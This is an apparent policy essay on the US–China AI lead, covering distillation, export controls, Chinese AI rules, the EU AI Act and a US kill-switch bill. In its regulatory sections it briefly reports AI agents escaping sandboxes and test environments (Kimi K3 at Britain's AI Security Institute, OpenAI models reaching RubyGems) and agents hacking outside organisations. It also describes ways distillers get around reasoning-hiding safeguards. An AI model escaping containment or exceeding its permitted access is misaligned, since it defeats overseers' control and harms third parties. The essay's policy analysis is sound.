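The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, produced the best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs. According to ChinaTalk's explanation of the estimate, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

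The numbers are consistent. A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Converting a compute ratio into months requires assuming a growth rate. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present position once its *effective* compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software) has grown sixteenfold. To do that in 13 months, it must grow about thirteenfold a year. Nobody knows the true rate well. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by several times each year, possibly ten times or more. For developers who are catching up, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic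 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year.

If only software improved, the follower would be 30 months behind with a threefold yearly gain, 14 months with a tenfold gain and 8 months with a sixtyfold gain. Growth in chips would shorten all of these lags. The 13-month figure is therefore a reasonable middle estimate with a very wide margin of error. The highest rates probably overstate how fast a follower could improve alone, because some of the catching up that MIRI measured may come from distillation.

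The ratio of 16 is also questionable, because a model's quality depends on the compute that goes into one project, and countries divide theirs among many. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, made this point with older figures, in which OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. With a ratio of 8, the lead from compute would be 9.75 months, and if China is really 6.5 months behind, distillation would need to account for only about three months. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so a ratio of 16 is plausible for some pairs of companies.

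The 6.5 months for distillation is the weakest figure. In DeepSeek's best-known experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, which was far stronger. A large Chinese model may gain less from an American one that is only somewhat better. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written on AI policy for IFP, so his agreement isn't strong independent support.

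IFP counted only distillation, so ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from all the ways it follows the Americans closely. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do this.

### What China does for itself

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the effect of distillation is overstated. He accepts that data from frontier models gives a new reasoning model a good start, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow that progress substantially. Chan similarly told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognise Chinese labs' published innovations as genuine.

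Much of the evidence for this view concerns talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them work for American companies, so the figure overstates the talent available to Chinese labs, but a growing share now stays in China.

Chinese labs have also had good reason to economise on chips. *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in efficiency research, including the attention method DeepSeek developed to make its models cheaper to run. Kimi K3 matches Claude Fable 5 at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast. That skill speeds up research as well as products.

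ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains the whole gap between 13 months and 6.5. It cites an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that labs with more compute can run more experiments, and so should find software improvements at least as fast as labs with less. Chinese innovations also spread to American labs. This reasoning is persuasive in general, but a lab short of chips may still look harder for ways to use fewer of them.

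ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has come closest to testing this. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to Hindustan Times, he acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but said that distillation would at best let China keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. His admission suggests that distillation adds more than a little, since a company as rich as ByteDance should otherwise barely have noticed its absence. But one company's experience over a few months can't show how many months of progress distillation provides, and ByteDance's motives may have been mixed, since The Information reported that it wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

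The evidence supports a middle position. Chinese developers could build strong models alone, but they would probably be further behind.

### What slowing down would do to the lead

The formula below is the author's own illustration, not a forecast. In it, *g* is the leader's lead in months, and *f* is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. If *f* is 0, the follower works entirely alone, and if *f* is 1, the follower can move only as fast as the leader.

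Suppose the leader slows its research and ends up *d* months behind where it would have been. A follower working alone would gain all *d* months. But a share *f* of its progress slows too, which costs it *fd* months, so the new lead is about

*g* − *d* + *fd* = *g* − (1 − *f*)*d*.

Now suppose the leader keeps researching at full speed but releases each model *d* months later. Its best internal model is as good as it would have been without the delay, but the follower gets new models to learn from *d* months late. This sets the follower back by up to *fd* months, so the true lead can grow to *g* + *fd*. It will usually grow by less, because the follower can still learn from conversations between researchers and from spying.

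With a lead of seven months and a slowdown or delay of six, the formula gives:

| Share of progress that depends on the leader (*f*) | Lead after a research slowdown | Largest true lead after a release delay | Slowdown that would use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 months | 8.2 months | 8.75 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 5.8 months | 11.8 months | 35 months |

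If *f* is 0.2, those who fear that China would win are nearly right about research slowdowns, since a nine-month slowdown would be enough to lose the lead. If *f* is 0.8, a year-long slowdown would reduce the lead by only 2.4 months. A release delay doesn't reduce the true lead at any value of *f*. The lead measured by release dates would still shrink by as much as in a research slowdown, because that comparison leaves out the models the leader is holding back.

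IFP's figures imply an *f* of 0.5 if distillation closes a constant proportion of the gap that chips create. Chips alone would put the Americans 13 months ahead, and distillation halves that to 6.5. If the Americans lost four months, chips alone would put them nine months ahead and distillation would reduce that to 4.5, so their lead would shrink by two months. If distillation instead closed a fixed 6.5 months of the gap, however close the follower came, the same slowdown would cut the lead to 2.5 months, and *f* would be 0. The proportional version seems more likely, because a follower has little to learn from a model that is barely better than its own.

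On that version, the Americans could lose 13 months before China caught up, twice what the leaderboards suggest. A follower can get close to the leader by copying, but it has to do its own work to get ahead. Zhang made the same point about distillation, which is a better reason for Americans not to worry about a modest slowdown than any current benchmark score.

The formula holds *f* constant, but Chinese developers could keep learning from models that are already public, so a short slowdown might hardly affect them at first. A follower with less to copy may also spend more on its own research, as ByteDance has. The formula also gives every month of research the same value, but if AI systems increasingly build their successors, a month lost late in the process could set developers back far more than a month lost now.

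### Chips, defences and theft

A government that wants a larger lead can also try to slow its rival. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain more time for managing risks.

Export controls limit China's compute, but distillation weakens them because it lets a company get by with fewer chips. By IFP's arithmetic, halving China's compute would add 3.25 months to the lead that chips alone produce. If distillation still halved that larger lead, the actual lead would grow by only about 1.6 months, from 6.5 to 8.1.

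The controls also have large gaps. China will still get about two-thirds of its AI computing power from American chips at the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026 its companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers supply other chips. Renting is the largest channel, because American rules long allowed Chinese companies to use foreign data centres containing chips they couldn't legally import. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. The White House has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

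Washington has since tightened the rules on rentals, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. On 16 November the government announced further restrictions on chip sales. These may be slow to affect the most advanced models. Heim argued in 2025, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, that a chip shortage limits a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, because a company can still gather enough chips for one flagship model. Chinese hardware is also improving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that an older Huawei chip had a third of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price, though Western chips remained better at moving data.

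Defences against distillation reduce *f* directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests, even when Claude refuses them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. At OpenAI, the share of attempts in which hired testers recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

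Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and its figure can't include collection it fails to detect. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers that provide access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models improve a great deal by training on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning protects even less in coding, because the customer has to see the code and the commands the model runs. A Chinese lab can test the code automatically and train on whatever works.

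If the defences held well enough that distillation closed only a quarter of the compute gap instead of half, the lead would grow from 6.5 months to 9.75. Each month of slowdown would shorten the lead by 0.75 months instead of 0.5, since the follower would depend less on the leader, but after a four-month slowdown the Americans would still be 6.75 months ahead instead of 4.5. Better defences therefore leave more room for a research slowdown, but they reduce the benefit of a release delay because there is less copying left to postpone. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the measured gap could reach nine months if the restrictions prove effective. Anthropic has claimed that closing the chip loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is optimistic about enforcement and would also suit its business.

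A rival that stole a model's weights would have the finished model without paying to train it or waiting for its release. The lead in models would fall to almost nothing until the leader built a better one, though the rival would still need chips to run the stolen model widely and expertise to improve it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed their research, there would be less capable models and worse algorithms to steal. Delaying releases doesn't reduce what can be stolen, because companies continue to build stronger models and keep them on their servers for longer, while the lead depends entirely on keeping them secret.

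## What Chinese law already requires of Chinese developers

China began regulating generative AI in August 2023 and has since added rules on labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents. The rival-wins objection would be stronger if Chinese developers faced no such rules, but how much the rules weaken it depends more on which activity they slow than on their purpose. Chinese companies may lose customers if a rule delays public releases in China, but only a rule that slowed their research would lengthen the American lead in models.

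### Registering a service

The central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven government bodies issued together. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (as translated in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies), a phrase broad enough to cover any popular chatbot. A company offering such a service must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

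When preparing training data, the company must use lawful sources, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, write clear rules for the people who label examples, and spot-check their work. It then assesses the service and makes two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe one filing for the algorithm, with the CAC's central office, and one for the generative service, with its provincial office. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, interprets the law as requiring the assessment before the public can use the service.

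The duties continue after launch. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report the incident. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. In serious cases, regulators can suspend the service.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had completed a separate local registration because they call a model already on the register. Cui (2025) reported 64 services on the main register in December 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The CAC therefore completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month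 in the first ten months of 2026.

Those figures don't show how long a company waits, because the CAC's notice gives neither application dates nor refusals. They don't count models or companies either, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out, which suggests indirectly that registration doesn't regularly hold up the leading companies for many months.

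### What the tests look for

Since November 2025, companies have had a national standard to test against, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the standard as the de facto benchmark for registering a large model. A 2024 predecessor, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, set separate requirements for the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures.

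The draft standard for training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, uses "safety" in an unusual sense. According to the introduction to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the term covers physical safety and disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. The 2023 measures likewise require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They also ban content that incites subversion or separatism, alongside terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred.

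The filing requirement, too, is based on influence over the public rather than on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. A weak chatbot open to the public can therefore need an assessment, while a far stronger model used only by a company's own engineers does not. A model trained to refuse requests about terrorism will probably refuse some requests about weapons too. But a company could pass the required tests without learning much about whether its model can escape a secure environment or help make a pathogen.

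Three later additions have changed these requirements only slightly. One, in force since September 2025, requires companies to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other country's.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes them as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. The wording quoted in *Boiling the Frog* is softer. It directs the state to strengthen these things, which gives regulators a mandate but doesn't set companies a specific new test.

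The rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, are much more concrete. They cover companion chatbots and other services that imitate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants and scientific research. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must assess safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It may not offer virtual partners to minors. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been chatting. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can also order a provider to close the service. These requirements are a real burden for companion apps but have little to do with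 the race to build frontier AI.

### Catastrophic risk

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese officials' writing about catastrophic risk to a safety framework of September 2024, whose drafters thought a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

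Binding duties have been slower to follow. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. *Boiling the Frog* finds that, for lower-risk uses such as office work, the approach relies on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026) reports that a mandatory safety standard for agents is forthcoming, and that Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

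On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that developers would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the final rules set conditions on training, China would for the first time have a general safety law that could slow frontier research. The legislation is still only planned, and a comprehensive AI law has been on the State Council's legislative agenda since 2023 without being enacted.

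### Developers' promises and their published tests

Some Chinese developers have promised more than the law requires. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its severe risks can't be kept below thresholds set in advance. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that covered safety testing.

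Outsiders can't easily tell how well developers keep such promises. Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3 left out cybersecurity, so the public evidence about the model's cyber abilities comes largely from the American and British governments. In August 2026 the model bypassed a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot may have run similar tests without publishing the results. Chinese standards allow a developer to commission an outside safety assessment, but The Straits Times reports no requirement to do so.

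An outsider would have learned more about whether K3 was dangerous from foreign testers than from the company that made it. However, one model's launch doesn't show how a whole industry tests, and a sandbox escape doesn't prove that the developer was careless, since American models have escaped too.

### Research, internal use and exports

The most important exemption, in Article 2 of the 2023 measures, covers companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, test it and use it to build the next one before filing anything. The table compares this with the companion rules and with export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026.

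| Rules | Research and internal use | Services offered only abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Exempt until the company offers a service to the mainland public | Outside the rules |
| Companion rules, 2026 | Research excluded, internal use probably exempt | Outside the rules |
| Draft export controls, 2026 | No limit on use inside China | Websites, apps and API access exempt, but transfers of some model weights need a licence |

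Ethics rules issued in March 2026 may be an exception, because they apply based on the activity rather than a public launch and so could cover research. Latham & Watkins explain that organisations whose AI activities could pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review those activities, and that outside experts must also review some work affecting human behaviour, emotions or health. These reviews seem more likely to delay a study of emotional manipulation than the training of a general-purpose model.

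Registration also affects training indirectly. A company that hopes to launch in China has to clean and document its data to satisfy censors, and may have to retrain a model that gives forbidden answers. This work takes staff and computing power from other projects. No published figure shows that it delays a leading lab by months, and Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the American frontier while following these rules.

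Chinese law therefore slows public releases in China by an unknown amount and barely slows frontier research. This weakens the objection that China would gain from American restrictions, but more for some measures than for others. If Congress required a safety assessment before a public launch, American companies would take on a kind of duty that their Chinese competitors already have, though the tests would cover different things. Chinese law has no equivalent of pacing, so those who make the objection are right that China does not currently restrain its developers in that way.

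The export proposal could hold back Chinese models in foreign markets, where many of their users are. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten on one of several measures. As of October, no released Chinese model was thought to have used more than about a fifth of the training threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter threshold.

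The government has softened the proposal for open-weight developers. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source development. ChinaTalk says companies may rush out large models before the rules become final, which would speed up releases rather than delay them.

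The rules could be more difficult for companies that run models abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, and that licences could be automatic if the Chinese provider owns the infrastructure. Many Chinese companies rent their infrastructure, so they may not qualify for automatic licences.

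Part of the draft does address dangerous capabilities. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But these rules would not stop a company from developing such technology in China. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal, although exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies.

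### Would Beijing relax its rules?

One could still argue that China's rules are no real handicap, because Beijing would relax them if they made China fall behind. Chinese officials have left themselves room to do so. The 2023 measures call for "tolerant and cautious" regulation and equal emphasis on development and security. Wang said the government would review its new rules periodically and adjust provisions that no longer fit. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies experiment under looser requirements.

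The record since 2023 gives less support to this view. Beijing has kept adding legal requirements while its companies were behind the Americans and short of chips, and its export proposal threatens some of the openness that made Chinese models popular abroad. It would probably give up its controls on political content last, since they protect the Party's position. It might more readily shorten the wait for registration or excuse business software from some of the tests.

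Relaxing these rules could help Chinese companies win customers sooner, and those sales might pay for more research. But it would do little to speed up the research directly, because most of that work is already exempt.

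## Safety rules that every company must meet to sell into a market

Chinese regulators control what companies offer to the public in mainland China but mostly don't regulate what the same companies offer abroad. Rules like these depend on where the customers are rather than where the developer is based. A market-access rule is a rule of this kind that applies to both foreign and domestic sellers. It partly answers the objection that a rival nation would gain, because the rival's companies must also obey the rule to sell there.

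The European Union has the most developed example, and an unusual one, since most of the frontier developers it regulates are American or Chinese.

### From launch to fine

The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even for free. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission, the EU's executive, considers a model to be on the market if the company offers it through a chatbot or an API (which lets other software query the model), or uploads it to a public repository.

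Every such company must document how it built the model, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model isn't dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

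The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't need approval before launch, so the delay depends mostly on how long its own safety work takes.

Article 54 also requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU before launch. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. The representative gives regulators someone to contact, and the duty to resign and report makes it harder for a company to appoint one and then ignore the law.

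Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require changes. A 2026 Commission regulation covers how independent experts take part in these evaluations. Under Article 93 the Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

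Because the fine is based on worldwide sales, companies that make a small share of their sales in the EU may have more reason to leave. Suppose a company has annual sales of €10 billion, which makes its maximum fine €300 million. If €3 billion of those sales are in the EU, it has good reason to comply and stay. If only €200 million are, one maximum fine would cost more than a year of European sales, and the company might prefer to leave. A small start-up also risks a large fine, since the €15 million maximum applies even if 3 per cent of its sales would be far less.

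### Who has signed up, and what the Commission has done

To show that they comply, companies can follow a voluntary code with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. In September 2026, the signatories listed in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

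The leading Chinese developers haven't signed, but the law still applies to them, and they must show in some other way that they comply. Outsiders have less evidence for judging whether they do. The same is true of Meta, an American company that also refused to sign.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety and security, and the Commission did not name the recipients.

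Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation, after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Soares' *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems.

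Public enforcement has so far consisted of questions and warnings. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office has about 125 staff, and a lawmaker and a researcher quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* both think it needs far more.

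It isn't yet clear whether the Commission will pursue Chinese companies as hard as American ones. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was hiring 38 people to monitor developers including DeepSeek. But the only companies publicly linked to the safety requests are American. That may be because their agents caused the known incidents. Even so, a rule written to treat companies equally could still be enforced mainly against those that are easiest to reach.

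Inspectors also depend on the developer's government for access to models. After American export control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. China's proposed export controls could cause similar trouble if European inspectors needed a copy of a Chinese model's weights.

### Before a model reaches the market

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except testing "in real world conditions". It therefore seems not to cover a model that a developer builds but never releases.

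The Commission disagrees, at least in part. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. Regnier said the law applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament warned that the rules don't cover research or testing. One of them, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, still believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on how those powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act was written to regulate products.

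The real-world exception may not settle the matter, because the Act describes real-world testing as something a company does to gather data. That poorly describes an agent that escapes from a laboratory and breaks into another firm's computers.

It is similarly unclear whether the rules cover internal deployment, a company's use of its own unreleased models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are "essential" to a product or service it sells. A regulator could argue that a model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to it. The company could reply that the code is for a product that isn't on sale yet. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can decide.

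Even on the Commission's reading, the law doesn't limit how fast a company may do research. It requires safety work during development, which takes staff and computing power, but the company can keep training models while it does this work. The law will therefore probably have little effect on the American lead in models, and its duty to protect models from theft may even help preserve that lead. The public summary of training data could help competitors a little, but the more revealing technical documents go to the AI Office on request.

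### What equal treatment answers

In the earlier example of three companies, the outsider lost its advantage once it faced the same fine as everyone else. The same applies to delays. If an American and a Chinese company each need six weeks to test a new model before launching it in Europe, the rule doesn't help either one take European customers from the other.

A market-access rule also takes away a reason to relocate. A developer that moved from California to Singapore would face the same European rules as before.

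The costs won't be exactly equal. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more customers, and one already used to dealing with regulators will probably comply faster. Both differences currently favour the big American developers over Chinese start-ups. But a government that regulates its home market also puts its own companies at a disadvantage, because they usually have the most to lose there. If Congress passed a market-access rule, OpenAI could hardly abandon American customers, whereas a Chinese company could do without them and keep selling at home and elsewhere.

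The Chinese companies are big at home, according to 80,000 Hours, which reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users. An American or European rule doesn't affect what a Chinese company offers its domestic customers or how it spends the revenue from them.

Such a rule also cannot control what the Chinese government builds for itself. The EU exempts even AI systems sold or used in Europe if they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A market-access rule therefore offers little direct reassurance to someone who mainly worries about the Chinese military, but it has the advantage that it need not slow American military research either.

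### Free downloads and delayed launches

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because people can use them without ongoing contact with the developer. EU rules do cover them, because uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. A developer that charges nothing still has duties if it publishes the model as part of its business.

Those duties are lighter if the licence is genuinely free, the weights and other technical details are public, and the developer doesn't make money from the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but doesn't need a European representative or the full technical documents. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

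If the Commission orders a model withdrawn after its release, a repository can remove its copy, but thousands of companies may already have their own. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 doesn't need Moonshot's permission to keep running it. Exclusion is therefore a serious threat to a developer that sells access, but a weak one to a developer that has already given its model away and wants nothing more from Europe.

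A developer can also prohibit the use of its model in the EU. If a company outside the EU then builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, that company becomes responsible for the model under the Commission's guidelines. The duties may therefore fall on a small software firm that doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

Meta used its licence in a similar way in 2024, when it barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2. It blamed unpredictable regulation, though its dispute was partly about data protection rather than AI safety. People in the EU could still use products that other companies built with those versions.

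When a company delays or cancels a European launch, Europeans go without the product, but the company's research can continue at full speed. A Chinese competitor gains European customers only if it meets the rules or evades them. The rules therefore do little to help a rival nation in the AI race, though they can leave the people they were meant to protect worse off.

### A threshold that might spare Chinese developers

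Rules for frontier AI need a way to exempt small companies. But a badly chosen threshold can also exempt a foreign company with a very capable model, so the rule binds mainly domestic firms. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, shows how this could happen.

A bill sponsored by Rep. Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and cut off users, and to report dangerous incidents within 15 days. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress.

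The bill applies the same rules to companies of every nationality. It covers a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others through an API or a similar service, and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

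Using American prices for everyone is sensible, because a Chinese company can't escape the test by getting cheap or subsidised chips. But the largest Chinese models may still fall below the $100 million threshold. As an illustration, if a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in that time, $100 million buys 6 × 10²⁵ operations. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that no Chinese model released by October had used more than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training. A model trained with that many would be at twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only a third of the American one.

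The real gap could be smaller, because the bill refers to the computing power used to develop a system, which might include experiments and failed training runs. But distillation widens the gap again. If it is worth four times as much computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimated, a follower could spend $90 million to match an American model that cost $360 million. The bill would then cover the American model but not its equally capable copy.

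The revenue test raises the same problem. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. On average, each of the six earns about a sixtieth of the American pair's total, so the pair would have to earn about $30 billion a year before that average reached $500 million. ByteDance or Alibaba might earn enough above the average to meet the threshold while a start-up with a stronger model did not. One commenter in TechTarget calls the threshold "very, very high" and welcomes it for sparing ordinary businesses, but it would also spare a well-funded foreign laboratory with few paying customers.

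The bill may not cover developers that publish their weights, since free downloads bring in no revenue and the developer doesn't run the copies. It could instead cover an American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model, if the company earns enough from the model. That would be reasonable, because the cloud company, unlike Moonshot, can shut down the copies on its servers.

| How a Chinese developer supplies its model | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
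|---|---|---|
| Paid access in the regulated market | Covered | Covered only above both thresholds |
| Free download of the weights | Covered, with lighter duties below the systemic-risk threshold | Developer probably not covered, though a company hosting the model may be |
| Sales in China only | Not covered | No stated territorial limit, but very hard to enforce |
| Research use inside the company | Exempt, though the Commission claims some powers over testing | Not covered |

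These gaps would matter more if the bill imposed a heavier burden. Keeping a working off switch shouldn't delay a company's research by months. An emergency order, however, could shut down an American system while a Chinese one of similar ability stayed on the market. The order would still improve safety by stopping the system that had just caused an incident, but customers who needed a replacement might choose the Chinese model.

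The bill allows for corrections by having Homeland Security update the definitions every year, taking account of what a system can do and how its developer makes the weights available. Congress could also base the threshold on what companies spend instead of what they earn. *The Frontier Act* (2026), another House bill, defines spending on AI development to include amounts that a company pays in foreign commerce. A threshold based on that definition could cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little, though a Chinese company may be reluctant to show its accounts to American officials.

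### Would companies follow the rules everywhere?

A market-access rule can affect other markets if companies find it easier to apply the same standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because companies often adopt EU standards worldwide even where no other government requires them to. In her account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The people or things regulated must also be unable to move away easily, and maintaining separate versions for different places must be costly for companies.

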